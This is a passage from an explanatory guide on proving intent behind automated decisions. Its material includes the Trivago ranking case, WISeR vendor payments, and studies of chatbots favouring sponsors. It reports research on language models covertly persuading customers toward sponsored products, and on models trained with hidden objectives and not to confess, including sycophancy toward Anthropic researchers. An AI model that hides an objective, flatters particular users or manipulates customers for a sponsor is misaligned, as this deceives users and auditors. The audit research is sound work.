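A paired test can also miss a preference that affects everybody equally. The benefits office applies its threshold of 50 to every claim, so the investigator would have to run the same claims at 80 and at 50. A test can also miss a preference if it covers only part of the process. EviCore's dial sets which requests go to a reviewer after the algorithm has estimated their chance of approval, so the algorithm could give identical estimates under both contracts. Public websites are much easier to test than insurers. An outsider who sends invented claims to an insurer may be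 committing fraud, so this kind of test usually needs a regulator, a court order or the deployer's consent.

### How Trivago ranked hotel offers

Trivago told Australian television viewers that its hotel-comparison site made it easy "to find the ideal hotel for the best price". For each hotel, the site gathered offers from booking sites and showed one in large green type. About 93 percent of clicks went to the offers in green. Booking sites paid Trivago a fee for each click, whether or not the visitor booked. They set the fee by bidding, and Trivago left out offers whose bids were too low.

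Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, sued in August 2018. It alleged that Trivago chose the top offer mainly by the size of the fee, while Trivago maintained that price counted for more. The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020) describes how a computer scientist for each side examined the algorithm, using Trivago's data for four cities on three dates. The algorithm gave each offer a score, based mostly on its price and an adjusted version of its fee, and the highest score won. The two experts agreed on the results:

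- A dearer offer came top, ahead of a cheaper one, in 66.8 percent of listings.
- The top offer was within 1 percent of the lowest price in 63.1 percent of listings, and more than 10 percent above it in about 11 percent.
- When the top offer was not the cheapest, it carried a higher fee than the cheapest offer 95.9 percent of the time.
- The difference in fees explained a dearer offer's win more than any other factor did.

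The 66.8 percent figure is less serious than it sounds, because in nearly half of those listings the top offer cost at most 1 percent more than the cheapest. The 95.9 percent figure is better evidence of Trivago's interest, because if stale prices or random faults had put more expensive offers on top, we would expect those offers to carry the lower fee fairly often.

### Why the experts disagreed

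The experts disagreed about how much the fee counted. Bajanov, for the ACCC, trained a model to predict which offers had won and measured how much each factor contributed to its predictions. Parkes, for Trivago, changed the algorithm's inputs and observed how the winner changed, much as in a paired test.

| | Importance of the fee | Importance of the price |
|---|---|---|
| Bajanov: what explains the actual winners | 52.9–59.2% | 0.7–1.0% |
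| Parkes: what changes the winner | 33.8–44.8% | 45.5–60.0% |

Both can be right. Suppose a site gives an offer five points for every dollar of fee and subtracts one for every dollar of price. An offer at $200 with a $1 fee scores −195. An offer at $201 with a $2 fee scores −191, so it wins because of its fee. If most offers are this close in price, the fee decides most contests, which is what Bajanov measured. But if the second offer's price rises to $210, its score falls to −200 and it loses. So price also has a strong influence, which is what Parkes measured. Parkes argued that booking sites had priced their offers so similarly because price mattered, which left the fee as a tie-breaker.

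Justice Moshinsky doubted that "tie-breaker" was the right word when the top offer cost substantially more than the cheapest. He did not choose between the methods, because they measured different things and the fee was a very significant factor under both. An investigator should ask for both calculations, since a deployer that reports only the second can understate how much its own revenue mattered for the people who used the system.

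### What the court found

In January 2020, the court ruled that Trivago had misled consumers by presenting its top offers as the cheapest or otherwise the most attractive. Trivago had already admitted that its promise to find the cheapest rates quickly and easily was misleading. It had also shown some rates beside a crossed-out higher price that was sometimes for a better type of room. Trivago appealed and lost in November 2020.

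The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022) set the penalty at A$44.7 million. The ACCC had asked for at least A$90 million, and Trivago had proposed no more than A$15 million. Over nearly three years, Trivago had earned at least A$53 million more in fees than it would have if the same visitors had clicked on the cheapest offers. Allowing for cancellations, visitors had overpaid for rooms by about A$30 million. Trivago pointed out that its profit margin was only 3.25 percent, so the extra fees had brought it about A$1.7 million in profit. Justice Moshinsky took the profit figure into account but considered the revenue relevant too.

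Moshinsky found that Trivago had designed the algorithm intentionally, "in the sense of not accidental", which Trivago did not appear to dispute. The ACCC also made claims about the company's state of mind. He did not need to decide these, but he doubted that the evidence was sufficient, and he could not reach a conclusion about senior managers' involvement. The experts had established what the algorithm rewarded and what that was worth to Trivago, but their findings could not show whether a manager had realised that customers would be misled.

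### Why several objectives fit the same choices

Parkes suggested a more generous reading of the ranking, in which the fee is a rough guide to quality. A booking site may bid more for an offer that visitors are likely to book, and visitors may be likely to book it because it is better. He compared top offers with the cheapest displayed offers in 85 listings and found that 87 percent of the pairs differed in something besides price, such as free cancellation or breakfast. Where the differences were statistically significant, they favoured the top offer.

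Moshinsky was not persuaded, because neither expert could see how booking sites chose their bids and Parkes had not estimated what the extras were worth. But the argument illustrates a general problem. Suppose that in every case an auditor tests, each extra dollar of fee comes with one extra point of quality. A system that adds three points to an offer's score per dollar of fee and ignores quality will rank these offers exactly like a system that adds three points per point of quality and ignores the fee. Testing more cases of the same kind would not show which system is in use, so the auditor needs cases that the two systems would rank differently.

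| Extra test | Explanations it separates |
|---|---|
| Give the worse offer the higher fee | Pursuing revenue, or measuring quality that usually comes with revenue |
| Vary the size of the deployer's gain | Pursuing revenue, or always favouring the same partners |
| Use cases where the deployer gains from a generous decision | Serving the deployer, or being strict with everyone |
| Remove the deployer's settings and instructions | The deployer's choices, or tendencies the vendor's product already had |
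| Shuffle the order of the options | Preferring an option, or preferring its place in the list |

The last two tests matter especially for language models. Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, had 28 models choose hotels in 3,600 tasks and inferred their preferences from the choices. The average booking ranged from $247 to $393 a night on identical tasks because the models traded price against quality differently. Some weaker models favoured one position in the list. A travel company whose assistant books expensive rooms might therefore have only chosen a model that tends to pick them, though it could have noticed this by comparing two models.

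Even perfect testing cannot show why a designer made a ranking reward fees. The ranking will behave identically whether the designer wants the money or believes that fees indicate quality, and only the design records can distinguish these motives. If Trivago's staff had believed that high bids meant better rooms, we would expect somebody to have checked, and an investigator could ask for the results.

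### Assistants that favour sponsors

A company that runs a shopping or travel assistant can use the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that customers do not see, to tell a language model whom to favour. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models. Each model had to recommend one of two flights, and the system prompt encouraged but did not require it to favour certain airlines. The sponsored flight cost almost twice as much. Eighteen of the models recommended it more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 percent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent. Results varied widely between models, and newer models may differ from these just as much, so an investigator should test the version that the deployer uses.

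Wu and colleagues also varied the commission from 1 to 20 percent and the customer's wealth from $400 to $200,000. A model that pursued the company's profit should recommend the sponsored flight more often as the commission rises, but most models responded more consistently to the customer's wealth than to the commission. This suggests they were following a hint to favour certain airlines rather than calculating what would earn the most. The evidence is weaker for models that chose the sponsored flight almost every time, because a higher commission could hardly increase how often they chose it.

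The system prompt is important evidence of what the deployer wanted, but it doesn't reliably show what the model did. When Wu and colleagues instructed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini to consider only the customer's interests, the models often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90 percent of the time. A deployer in this position could truthfully say that it had asked for the opposite, but it would still have to explain why it had not checked the results.

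Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured the effect on customers. They had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a fifth of the titles were sponsored. The sponsored titles were picked at random, so on average they were no better than the rest.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Share who chose one | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
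|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Instructions to persuade had far more effect than the order of the list, so an investigator who tests only the order could miss most of the effect. Few customers noticed the persuasion, so a lack of complaints would be very weak evidence that there was none.

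Sales figures are no substitute for a test either, because bookings rise whether an assistant steers travellers towards high-commission trips or finds them better ones (Liu 2026, *TourMart*). Liu instead uses a paired test in which a simulated traveller considers the same trip twice, once after reading a message from an assistant that knows the commissions and once after reading a plain factual description. In 143 borderline cases, the assistant's message raised acceptances by 7.69 percentage points, or 11 cases. A traveller simulated by a different model showed a rise of about 3 points. These figures do not predict real bookings, because the travellers were programs and the cases were borderline. The messages also differ in more than knowledge of commissions, since only the assistant's uses sales language. An equally enthusiastic message from an assistant that knew nothing about commissions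 would be a better control.

Small choices of method can greatly change the result of such an audit. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated Wu and colleagues' experiments on 12 models and used another language model to classify the replies. At first they gave the classifier too little room to finish its reasoning, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7 percent, although the original results implied about 65 percent for one of the models. A deployer could publish a figure like that in good faith, so an investigator should ask for the raw replies as well as the summary.

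The wording of the request matters too. When Maier and colleagues first asked for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations from ten open models fell from 46.9 percent to 1.0 percent. An auditor who writes careful questions could clear an assistant that steers most of its customers. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) evaluated 1,536 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*. The recommended products often changed when they repeated a request, so a single pair of different answers proves nothing. They advise auditors to repeat their requests and to test under the conditions that consumers face.

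### Objectives trained into a model

A deployer or vendor can also train a preference into the model itself, in which case the system prompt may contain no trace of it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measures how well auditors can find such preferences. It uses 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle bias towards self-promotion or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The models were also trained not to confess when asked. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times, and an attempt succeeded if one of the agent's ten guesses was right.

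The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue, raised the rate to 58.0 percent. Tools that examined the model's inner workings helped with some models but did worse overall. The lowest average success rate, 22.2 percent, was for models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing.

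The agent ran on a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a better investigator might achieve higher rates. People have also done better in at least one case. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. Behaviour that appears in ordinary replies is also easier to find, and the agent reliably detected self-promotion just by talking to the models. This should help anyone investigating a sales assistant, which has to promote something to benefit its operator.

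A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the model has one. If the search would find an existing objective 35.5 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers that probability only to 39 percent. An agent that makes ten guesses has usually made at least nine wrong ones, so the investigator should treat each guess as a lead and confirm it with a paired test.

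### Volkswagen and audits the deployer arranges

Black-box results don't always match how a system behaves in practice, although *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes them as guaranteed to do so. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars used signals such as steering-wheel position, speed and air pressure to recognise the official laboratory test, and it ran the full emission controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

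Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment, and published their results in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and recalled cars to correct the fault. California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found they still polluted too much. In September 2015, after regulators refused to approve the next year's models without an explanation, Volkswagen admitted what the software did.

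The road tests alone did not prove deception, because even a car with no cheating software can pollute more on a steep hill than in a laboratory. Code that detects a test and changes the emission controls is much harder to explain innocently. An investigator who finds a gap between test results and ordinary use should therefore look for what triggers the change.

A deployer that arranges its own audit can get a flattering result without hidden code by choosing the version, the settings, the sample of cases and the date. The benefits office could raise its threshold to 80 for the week of the audit and lower it afterwards. Employers subject to New York City's mandatory bias audits, for example, commission the auditor themselves. Even an honest auditor may then examine a system that is never used on applicants.

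The simplest safeguard is for the auditor to choose recent real cases, run them through the version under audit and compare the results with the decisions people received. If the office sent refusals to 2,000 claimants and the audited program refuses only 700 of them, the auditor has the wrong version or the wrong settings. For a public service, the auditor can also test it through ordinary customer accounts without warning the deployer.

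Auditors should also vary who they appear to be. One of Sheshadri and colleagues' models gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The auditing agent rarely discovered this in ordinary conversation. When the agent used a tool that made the model write messages as if it were the user, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on some versions of the model, because many of the users the model invented said they worked at Anthropic.

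A mismatch between the audited system and the live one may have an innocent cause, such as a vendor's update or a test copy without access to current data. The configuration history can also help identify the cause. An update would normally stay in place after the audit, so it probably wouldn't explain a threshold that rose the day before each audit and fell the day after.

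## Use regulatory disclosure

Many laws require deployers to publish some information about their systems, give it to a regulator or explain a decision to the person affected, so investigators do not always need an audit or a lawsuit to learn about a system. These disclosures vary widely in how much they reveal about what the deployer wanted.

| What the duty reveals | Example | What an investigator can do with it |
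|---|---|---|
| That a system is in use | New York City employers must tell job applicants about automated screening | Put a name and a date to the system |
| How it performs | Medicare Advantage insurers must publish their refusal rates | Look for unusual refusal rates and successful appeals |
| Why it decided a case | American lenders must give reasons for refusing credit | Compare the reason given then with the explanation given later |
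| What it was built and paid to do | EU rules will require makers of some systems to record what they optimise for | Find out what somebody asked for and rewarded |

The last kind is the most useful for establishing intent, because someone must set a system's objective and the vendor's pay before the system decides anything. A contract that pays the vendor for each refusal shows that the deployer was willing to reward refusals, which a high refusal rate alone cannot show. But few laws require deployers to disclose such terms. Most disclosure duties exist to help people correct mistakes or to expose discrimination, and neither purpose requires knowing the deployer's motive.

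### How WISeR pays its vendors

Traditional Medicare used to require advance approval for very few treatments. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the program, began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, cites an estimate that the pilot could affect up to 6.4 million people.

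Six technology companies, each covering one state, use AI to help review requests for 13 services, such as epidural injections for back pain. A doctor can treat the patient without submitting a request first, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays. CMS is the deployer, although the companies run their own software.

CMS says in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that it chose services with a history of fraud and overuse, some of which can injure patients who do not need them. It also says the pilot applies Medicare's existing coverage rules without changing them.

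CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out how the vendors earn their money. A vendor receives nothing for approving a request. For each refusal that stands, it receives

*B* × (1 − *D*) × 0.25 × *Q*.

*B* is what Medicare typically pays in that area for a visit that includes the treatment. *D* is the share of such claims that Medicare's contractors were already refusing as unnecessary in 2025. The formula includes *D* so that vendors earn nothing for savings that predate them. *Q* depends on a quality score for accuracy and timeliness. If *B* is $2,000 and *D* is 10 percent, the vendor earns the following amounts.

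| Quality score | *Q* | Payment per refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 85–100% | 1.00 | $450.00 |
| 60–84% | 0.95 | $427.50 |
| Below 60% | 0.90 | $405.00 |

Even the worst score cuts the vendor's pay by only a tenth, which the vendor could recover by issuing about 11 percent more refusals.

CMS revised the payment method in December 2025, shortly before the launch. An investigator would want to see the earlier terms and the reason for the change, because they might show what each side was bargaining for.

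### Whether the safeguards remove the incentive

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several safeguards. A clinician must review every refusal, CMS audits the vendors, and doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like. A vendor loses its payment if a resubmission or an appeal succeeds. CMS argues that this rewards accuracy, because the vendor bears the cost of every further review.

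Whether wrongful refusals are profitable for the vendor depends on how many doctors give up. Suppose each further review costs the vendor $50. A wrongful refusal costs it $50 if the doctor resubmits successfully and earns it $450 if the doctor gives up, so wrongful refusals are profitable on average once more than one doctor in ten gives up. This calculation leaves out the threat of sanctions, which may matter a great deal, since CMS can withhold payments or remove a vendor from the pilot.

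As the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains, a doctor can appeal only after providing the treatment and billing for it, so appeals do not protect patients who go without it. If a doctor resubmits a request more than 120 days after a refusal, CMS treats it as new, and approving it does not cancel the vendor's payment for the original refusal. CMS therefore pays vendors for refusing valid requests that doctors abandon, as well as for stopping invalid ones.

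CMS had reason to foresee this. A 2026 decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, says that CMS pays its regular contractors for the cost of their reviews (*U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*). DLA Piper says that earlier Medicare audits, which paid auditors a share of what they recovered, led to denials and a large backlog of appeals. *CMS Payment Model Navigator*, a guide to the agency's pilots, notes that prior authorization laws generally restrict pay that depends on coverage decisions.

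CMS could hardly say, then, that it had not considered the risk. But it announced the incentive openly and set penalties for wrongful refusals, which an agency that wanted to refuse valid requests would have had little reason to do. The penalties may be too weak, which would be evidence of carelessness or recklessness rather than intent.

### What the WISeR records show

On 29 January 2026, EFF asked CMS for the vendors' contracts, any tests of their software for accuracy or bias, and any audits of their work. CMS acknowledged the request but released nothing, so EFF sued on 25 March under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records. EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2026) asked the court to order the release of the records, not to stop the pilot.

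CMS released about 1,000 pages in September. Cohen and Guariglia (2026) report in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* that EFF published over 800 more in October. According to EFF, the first batch shows that two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, which handles Washington, refused more requests than it approved.

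The October batch includes warnings that CMS sent to four of the vendors. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, describes them:

- On 6 February CMS told Genzeon, in New Jersey, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days. The limit was three.
- On 20 February it told Innovaccer, in Ohio, that its online portal had missed an extended deadline, and threatened to withhold payments.
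- On 27 February it wrote to Zyter, in Arizona, after learning that the company had sent no decision letters at all.
- On 17 March it told Virtix that it had seen "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether the company was following guidance.

Only the letter to Virtix suggests that a vendor may have been refusing too much. The others mainly concern delays and missing letters. CMS pays vendors only for refusals, so they gain no money from these problems. Genzeon accepted responsibility for its backlog, and Zyter blamed technical problems and a late start. The rushed launch is a plausible explanation for both.

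Innovaccer's conduct is even harder to explain by greed. About a month before the launch, it warned CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. Because CMS would not postpone the launch, Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. A company trying to earn as much as possible from refusals probably would not have chosen to do that. The warning is more damaging to CMS, which knew before the launch that at least one vendor was not ready.

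Refusal rates alone prove little here. EFF's complaint cites officials in Texas who said that the vendor there initially approved 62 percent of requests, and that 84 percent succeeded after human review. EFF contrasts this with the more than 92 percent approved in Medicare Advantage, but WISeR covers only services that CMS thought doctors overused. If both Texas figures are shares of all requests, reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that had initially failed, which suggests they did more than sign what the software produced.

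The records also leave out some of the harm. In *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, Tahir (2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who gets regular injections for back pain. He spent ten hours on the road for one injection because he learned only on arrival that he needed approval. When the clinic asked him to come in again to fill out a form, he did not go. If he stops seeking treatment, that will not appear in the records as a refusal or an appeal.

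### What is still missing

The incentive in WISeR is now public, but how the software works is not. EFF's list of the released records includes contracts, status reports, forecasts by CMS's actuaries and applications from 66 companies, but no test results for the vendors' AI. Nobody outside CMS and the vendors can yet tell whether a vendor adjusted its software to refuse more requests, as former employees say EviCore did with its dial.

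The applications may help show what CMS wanted. Applicants had to describe what their technology would do, and the release includes the guidebook that CMS's reviewers used to choose among them. If the successful applicants promised large savings and the unsuccessful ones promised accuracy, that would be some evidence that CMS valued savings over accuracy.

Under the payment formula, a vendor earns more by refusing an expensive treatment than a cheap one. An investigator could also test whether pay led to wrongful refusals by having independent doctors review a random sample of refusals for each service. If wrongful refusals were much more common where the vendor earned more, its pay would be a likely cause. The investigator would still have to check whether the expensive treatments had more complicated rules, which could also explain the difference.

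CMS also skipped one form of disclosure when it launched the WISeR pilot. GAO ruled in May that the launch notice was a rule, which CMS should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance. In July the Senate voted against taking up a proposal to repeal the pilot, which was still running in November.

### What health insurers must disclose

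Investigators can request fewer public records about private insurers, so they depend more on what regulators make insurers report. Since 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances. CMS has told them that an algorithm may assist with a decision but that they remain responsible for following this rule.

From 2026, a separate CMS rule requires these insurers, among others, to give a specific reason for each request they refuse. They must also publish yearly figures on their websites, including the shares of requests that they approved, refused and approved after appeal, and how long decisions took. The first figures, covering 2025, were due by 31 March 2026.

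These figures are useful for comparing an insurer's results from year to year, but they have large gaps. An insurer does not have to report whether an algorithm was involved or how many people appealed, and an investigator needs the number of appeals to calculate the range of possible error rates. It also reports one figure for all services together. If one treatment accounts for 2 percent of requests, the insurer can refuse half of those requests and about 4 percent of the rest, and still report an overall refusal rate of 5 percent.

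California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only licensed professionals to refuse care as medically unnecessary under the health plans it covers. Any software involved must consider the patient's own history. Insurers must describe in their written policies how they use and oversee the software, and the state regulator may inspect the software itself.

Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) lists newer laws on human review in Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Indiana. Arizona's law, for example, forbids medical directors from relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. These laws mostly govern who makes a decision. They do not require an insurer to disclose what it hoped to gain from the software, but a regulator checking compliance may collect records relevant to its motives.

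State insurance commissioners can demand such records through an examination, a formal inspection of how an insurer treats its customers. In December 2023 their national association issued a model bulletin telling insurers to expect questions about how they develop, test and oversee AI, and about their contracts with vendors. An investigator without these powers can ask the commissioner whether the insurer has been examined and which findings are public.

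### What regulators found about Colossus

Much of what regulators find can stay in their files, as the examination of Allstate shows. Insurance regulators from many states investigated whether the company had tuned its Colossus software to underpay injury claims. The investigation ended in October 2010 with a $10 million settlement covering 45 states.

The examiners found that Allstate had tuned the Colossus software inconsistently between regions and supervised it poorly, but they did not find that it had systematically underpaid claims. Allstate agreed to adopt a uniform method for choosing the past claims used in tuning, to strengthen its oversight and to tell claimants that it might use Colossus.

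Inconsistent tuning across regions is weak evidence of intent. A company with a central plan to cut payments might be expected to apply it everywhere, but regional managers could also have competed to save money. To choose between these explanations, an investigator would need each region's list of exclusions and its payments before and after the tuning.

The examiners could ask for records of what Allstate had built the system to do, while claimants gained only a notice that the system existed. Claimants would not learn from such a notice that someone had excluded the most expensive past cases, but their lawyers would at least know which software to ask about.

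### Reasons for individual decisions

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American lender that refuses an application must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Under the official commentary on the rule, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" can be enough of a reason. The applicant may not learn, for example, that the lender raised its required score last month to reduce its losses.

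The reasons a lender gives for denying credit are more useful when an investigator looks at many denial letters together. If a lender tells a court that it tightened its lending because of fraud, but its letters from that month mostly cite low income, it will have to explain the difference. The investigator should also check that the reasons match the factors that lowered the applicants' scores, since the lender may have chosen them from a standard list.

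European law can require a fuller explanation. A mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her a poor credit risk. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually used to assess her data. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but Dun & Bradstreet might satisfy the duty by explaining how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

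An investigator who collects enough of these explanations can detect a change in the threshold. At the benefits office, a claimant who scored 63 might learn which details would have brought the score below 50. A year earlier, a claimant with the same details would have learned that the office was paying the claim. The director's decision appears in neither explanation, but comparing them shows that something changed between the two dates.

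The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a record of purpose. The maker of a high-risk system must document what the system is designed to optimise for, the main design choices and the reasons for them. Regulators can demand these documents, but the public cannot. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits and health insurance pricing, but does not mention private insurers' decisions on claims.

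The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them until December 2027 for uses such as these. Even then, the documents will mainly record the vendor's choices. The benefits office's vendor might explain why it recommended a threshold of 80, but the reason for lowering it to 50 would still be in the director's files.

### New York City's hiring audits

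A disclosure duty must also be enforceable. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants. The summary compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities.

For a study published in 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Some of the other employers may not have broken the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, believes its tool falls outside the law or is ignoring the law.

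The city's own checks were not much help. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller reported that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

Even a perfect audit under this law would not reveal what the employer wanted. It could show that a tool selects fewer women, but not whether the employer knew this when it chose the tool or what it had asked the vendor to predict. The date of the first published audit may still be useful, because an employer that kept using the tool unchanged afterwards could not easily claim that it didn't know the result.

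### The case against wider disclosure

Vendors object that disclosure would give away trade secrets. This concern is reasonable for source code and training data, which a competitor could copy, but less persuasive for a system's purpose or how a deployer pays for it. CMS announced in advance that WISeR vendors would receive a share of the savings, and 66 companies still applied. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice ruled that a company claiming secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest against the individual's. An investigator can propose the same arrangement when a deployer refuses to hand over its settings.

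Deployers also fear that people will game the system. If a WISeR vendor published exactly what makes its software approve a request, a dishonest clinic could write its notes to match. Publishing a fraud-detection threshold carries the same risk, though old thresholds are safer to publish than current ones. But knowing that the vendor earns 25 percent of the savings would not help a clinic cheat. Payment terms, staff targets and the objective of a system are therefore usually safer to publish than its detailed rules, and they are better evidence of intent.

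The burden of compliance is a more serious objection, especially for small deployers. Caputo describes how decades of procedural requirements have slowed American agencies and led to "defensive documentation". In his example, changing a single air-quality limit took three years and required the government to process 700,000 comments. A duty to document every setting of every system could slow deployers in a similar way, and might make the few important records hard to find among thousands of routine ones.

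Caputo proposes a narrower duty for government agencies, which would keep a dossier on each AI system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. Agencies could keep the cost down by reusing one evaluation across many decisions. For the benefits office, the dossier should show when the threshold moved from 80 to 50 and whether anyone had tested the change.

But a deployer that expects outsiders to read its dossier will choose its words carefully. It will probably state its purpose as "accurate and consistent decisions", whatever the director told her staff. She might also decide not to commission a test run that would put 1,100 false denials on record. To prevent this, a law could require a test before any major change of settings, with separate counts of false denials and false approvals. The director could still describe her purpose as she liked, but she would know beforehand how the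 change would harm claimants.

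## Attribute a state of mind to the organisation: the Robodebt case

The benefits director saw the test run, needed the savings and chose the threshold, so an investigator can look to her intent to find the office's. In larger organisations, the knowledge, the motive and the decision often belong to different people. Suppose an analyst knows that a threshold of 50 would make the program refuse 1,100 valid claims, and a finance manager knows that the budget depends on another $5 million. A technician changes the setting on a project team's instructions. The director signs a plan called "stronger fraud controls" and never sees the analyst's figures. The office has turned away 1,100 valid claimants and kept their money, but perhaps nobody in it intended this, and the program can't have intended it because software has no mind.

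### Four ways to find an organisation's state of mind

Under the traditional approach, courts look for a *directing individual*, someone senior enough for their state of mind to count as the organisation's own. In a British case from 1971, a Tesco shop advertised cheap washing powder after the reduced packs had run out, because the manager had not checked the shelves. The House of Lords quashed Tesco's conviction because a shop manager was too junior to count as the company. In *Meridian* (1995), the Privy Council, which hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, took a more flexible view. It held that the purpose of the law in question determines whose knowledge counts, though the court still has to find a person.

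*Collective knowledge* adds together what different employees know. An American appeals court accepted this in 1987, when it upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals. The approach works better for knowledge than for intent. The analyst's figures and the finance manager's budget together contain everything the office needed to know, but combining them does not produce a decision to exploit claimants. Bant notes that critics call such models unprincipled.

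*Wilful blindness* treats a person as knowing a fact if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it. The director would be wilfully blind if she had guessed what the figures showed and told the analyst not to send them, but not if it had never occurred to her that valid claims were at risk.

Systems intentionality, Bant's own theory, starts with what the organisation does instead of what its members think.

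| Approach | What the investigator looks for | Likely result at the divided office |
|---|---|---|
| Directing individual | A senior person who knew or wanted the result | None, because the director never saw the figures |
| Collective knowledge | Facts that different employees knew | The office knew about the false denials, but intent remains unproven |
| Wilful blindness | Someone who suspected the result and avoided checking | Depends on why the figures never reached the director |
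| Systems intentionality | What the settings, checks and responses to complaints were suited to achieve | The office meant to run the program this way and must support any claim of mistake |

### The cook who keeps serving pancakes

Bant, an Australian law professor, builds her argument from an ordinary kitchen:

1. People carry out their intentions with the help of systems such as recipes and maps. Anyone who watches a cook follow a cake recipe can tell that she means to make a cake. She must also know certain things, such as what flour is, or she could not follow it.
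2. An organisation has no natural mind or memory, so it pursues its purposes through systems, including its procedures, software and division of work. These systems reveal its intentions, and in Bant's view they also embody them.
3. The organisation therefore knows whatever is obvious from the system's main features and necessary to run it. A company that deducts life insurance premiums from customers' accounts knows that customers die.
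4. A system includes the steps that its designer left out or removed. If the company never checks whether customers are still alive, that omission is part of the design.
5. The organisation's response to the results also counts. A cook who gets pancakes from a cake recipe may have made a mistake. If she gets them repeatedly and serves them to customers, she intends to make pancakes, whatever the recipe is called.
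6. An organisation that says its system produced a result by mistake therefore has to substantiate this.

Automating a step makes no difference, just as a cook's intentions are no harder to judge when she uses a food processor.

The sixth step would matter most to an investigator. Bant accepts that genuine errors happen, for example when an employee presses the wrong button or a programmer miscodes a rule. But the organisation has the configuration history and incident reports, so it is better placed than an outsider to prove such an error. She describes the organisation's task as an evidential burden, which ordinarily means that it must produce some evidence of the mistake, after which the other side still has to prove its case.

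The fifth step resembles the persistence test for honest errors, except that Bant would count the repeated results against the organisation even if nobody with authority had connected them.

### Diamantis on the extended corporate mind

Bant takes the idea of recipes and maps as mental supports from the American law professor Mihailis Diamantis. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), he borrows the philosophical thesis that a person's mind can include outside aids, such as a notebook they constantly rely on. He argues that the law should sometimes treat a company's algorithms as part of its mind. The company would then know information stored on its servers and intend the decisions its automated systems reach. Otherwise, he warns, companies could escape liability by replacing employees with algorithms.

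The two theories can give different answers. Suppose the benefits office's program learns by itself to refuse claimants who have moved house twice, and nobody notices. On Diamantis's approach, the office might have intended those refusals because its program made them. Bant regards automated systems as tools, so she would look at how the office used the program, such as whether staff checked the refusals and how they handled complaints. Her approach makes it easier to distinguish a fault that nobody noticed in its first week from one that the office tolerated for two years.

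### What the High Court endorsed

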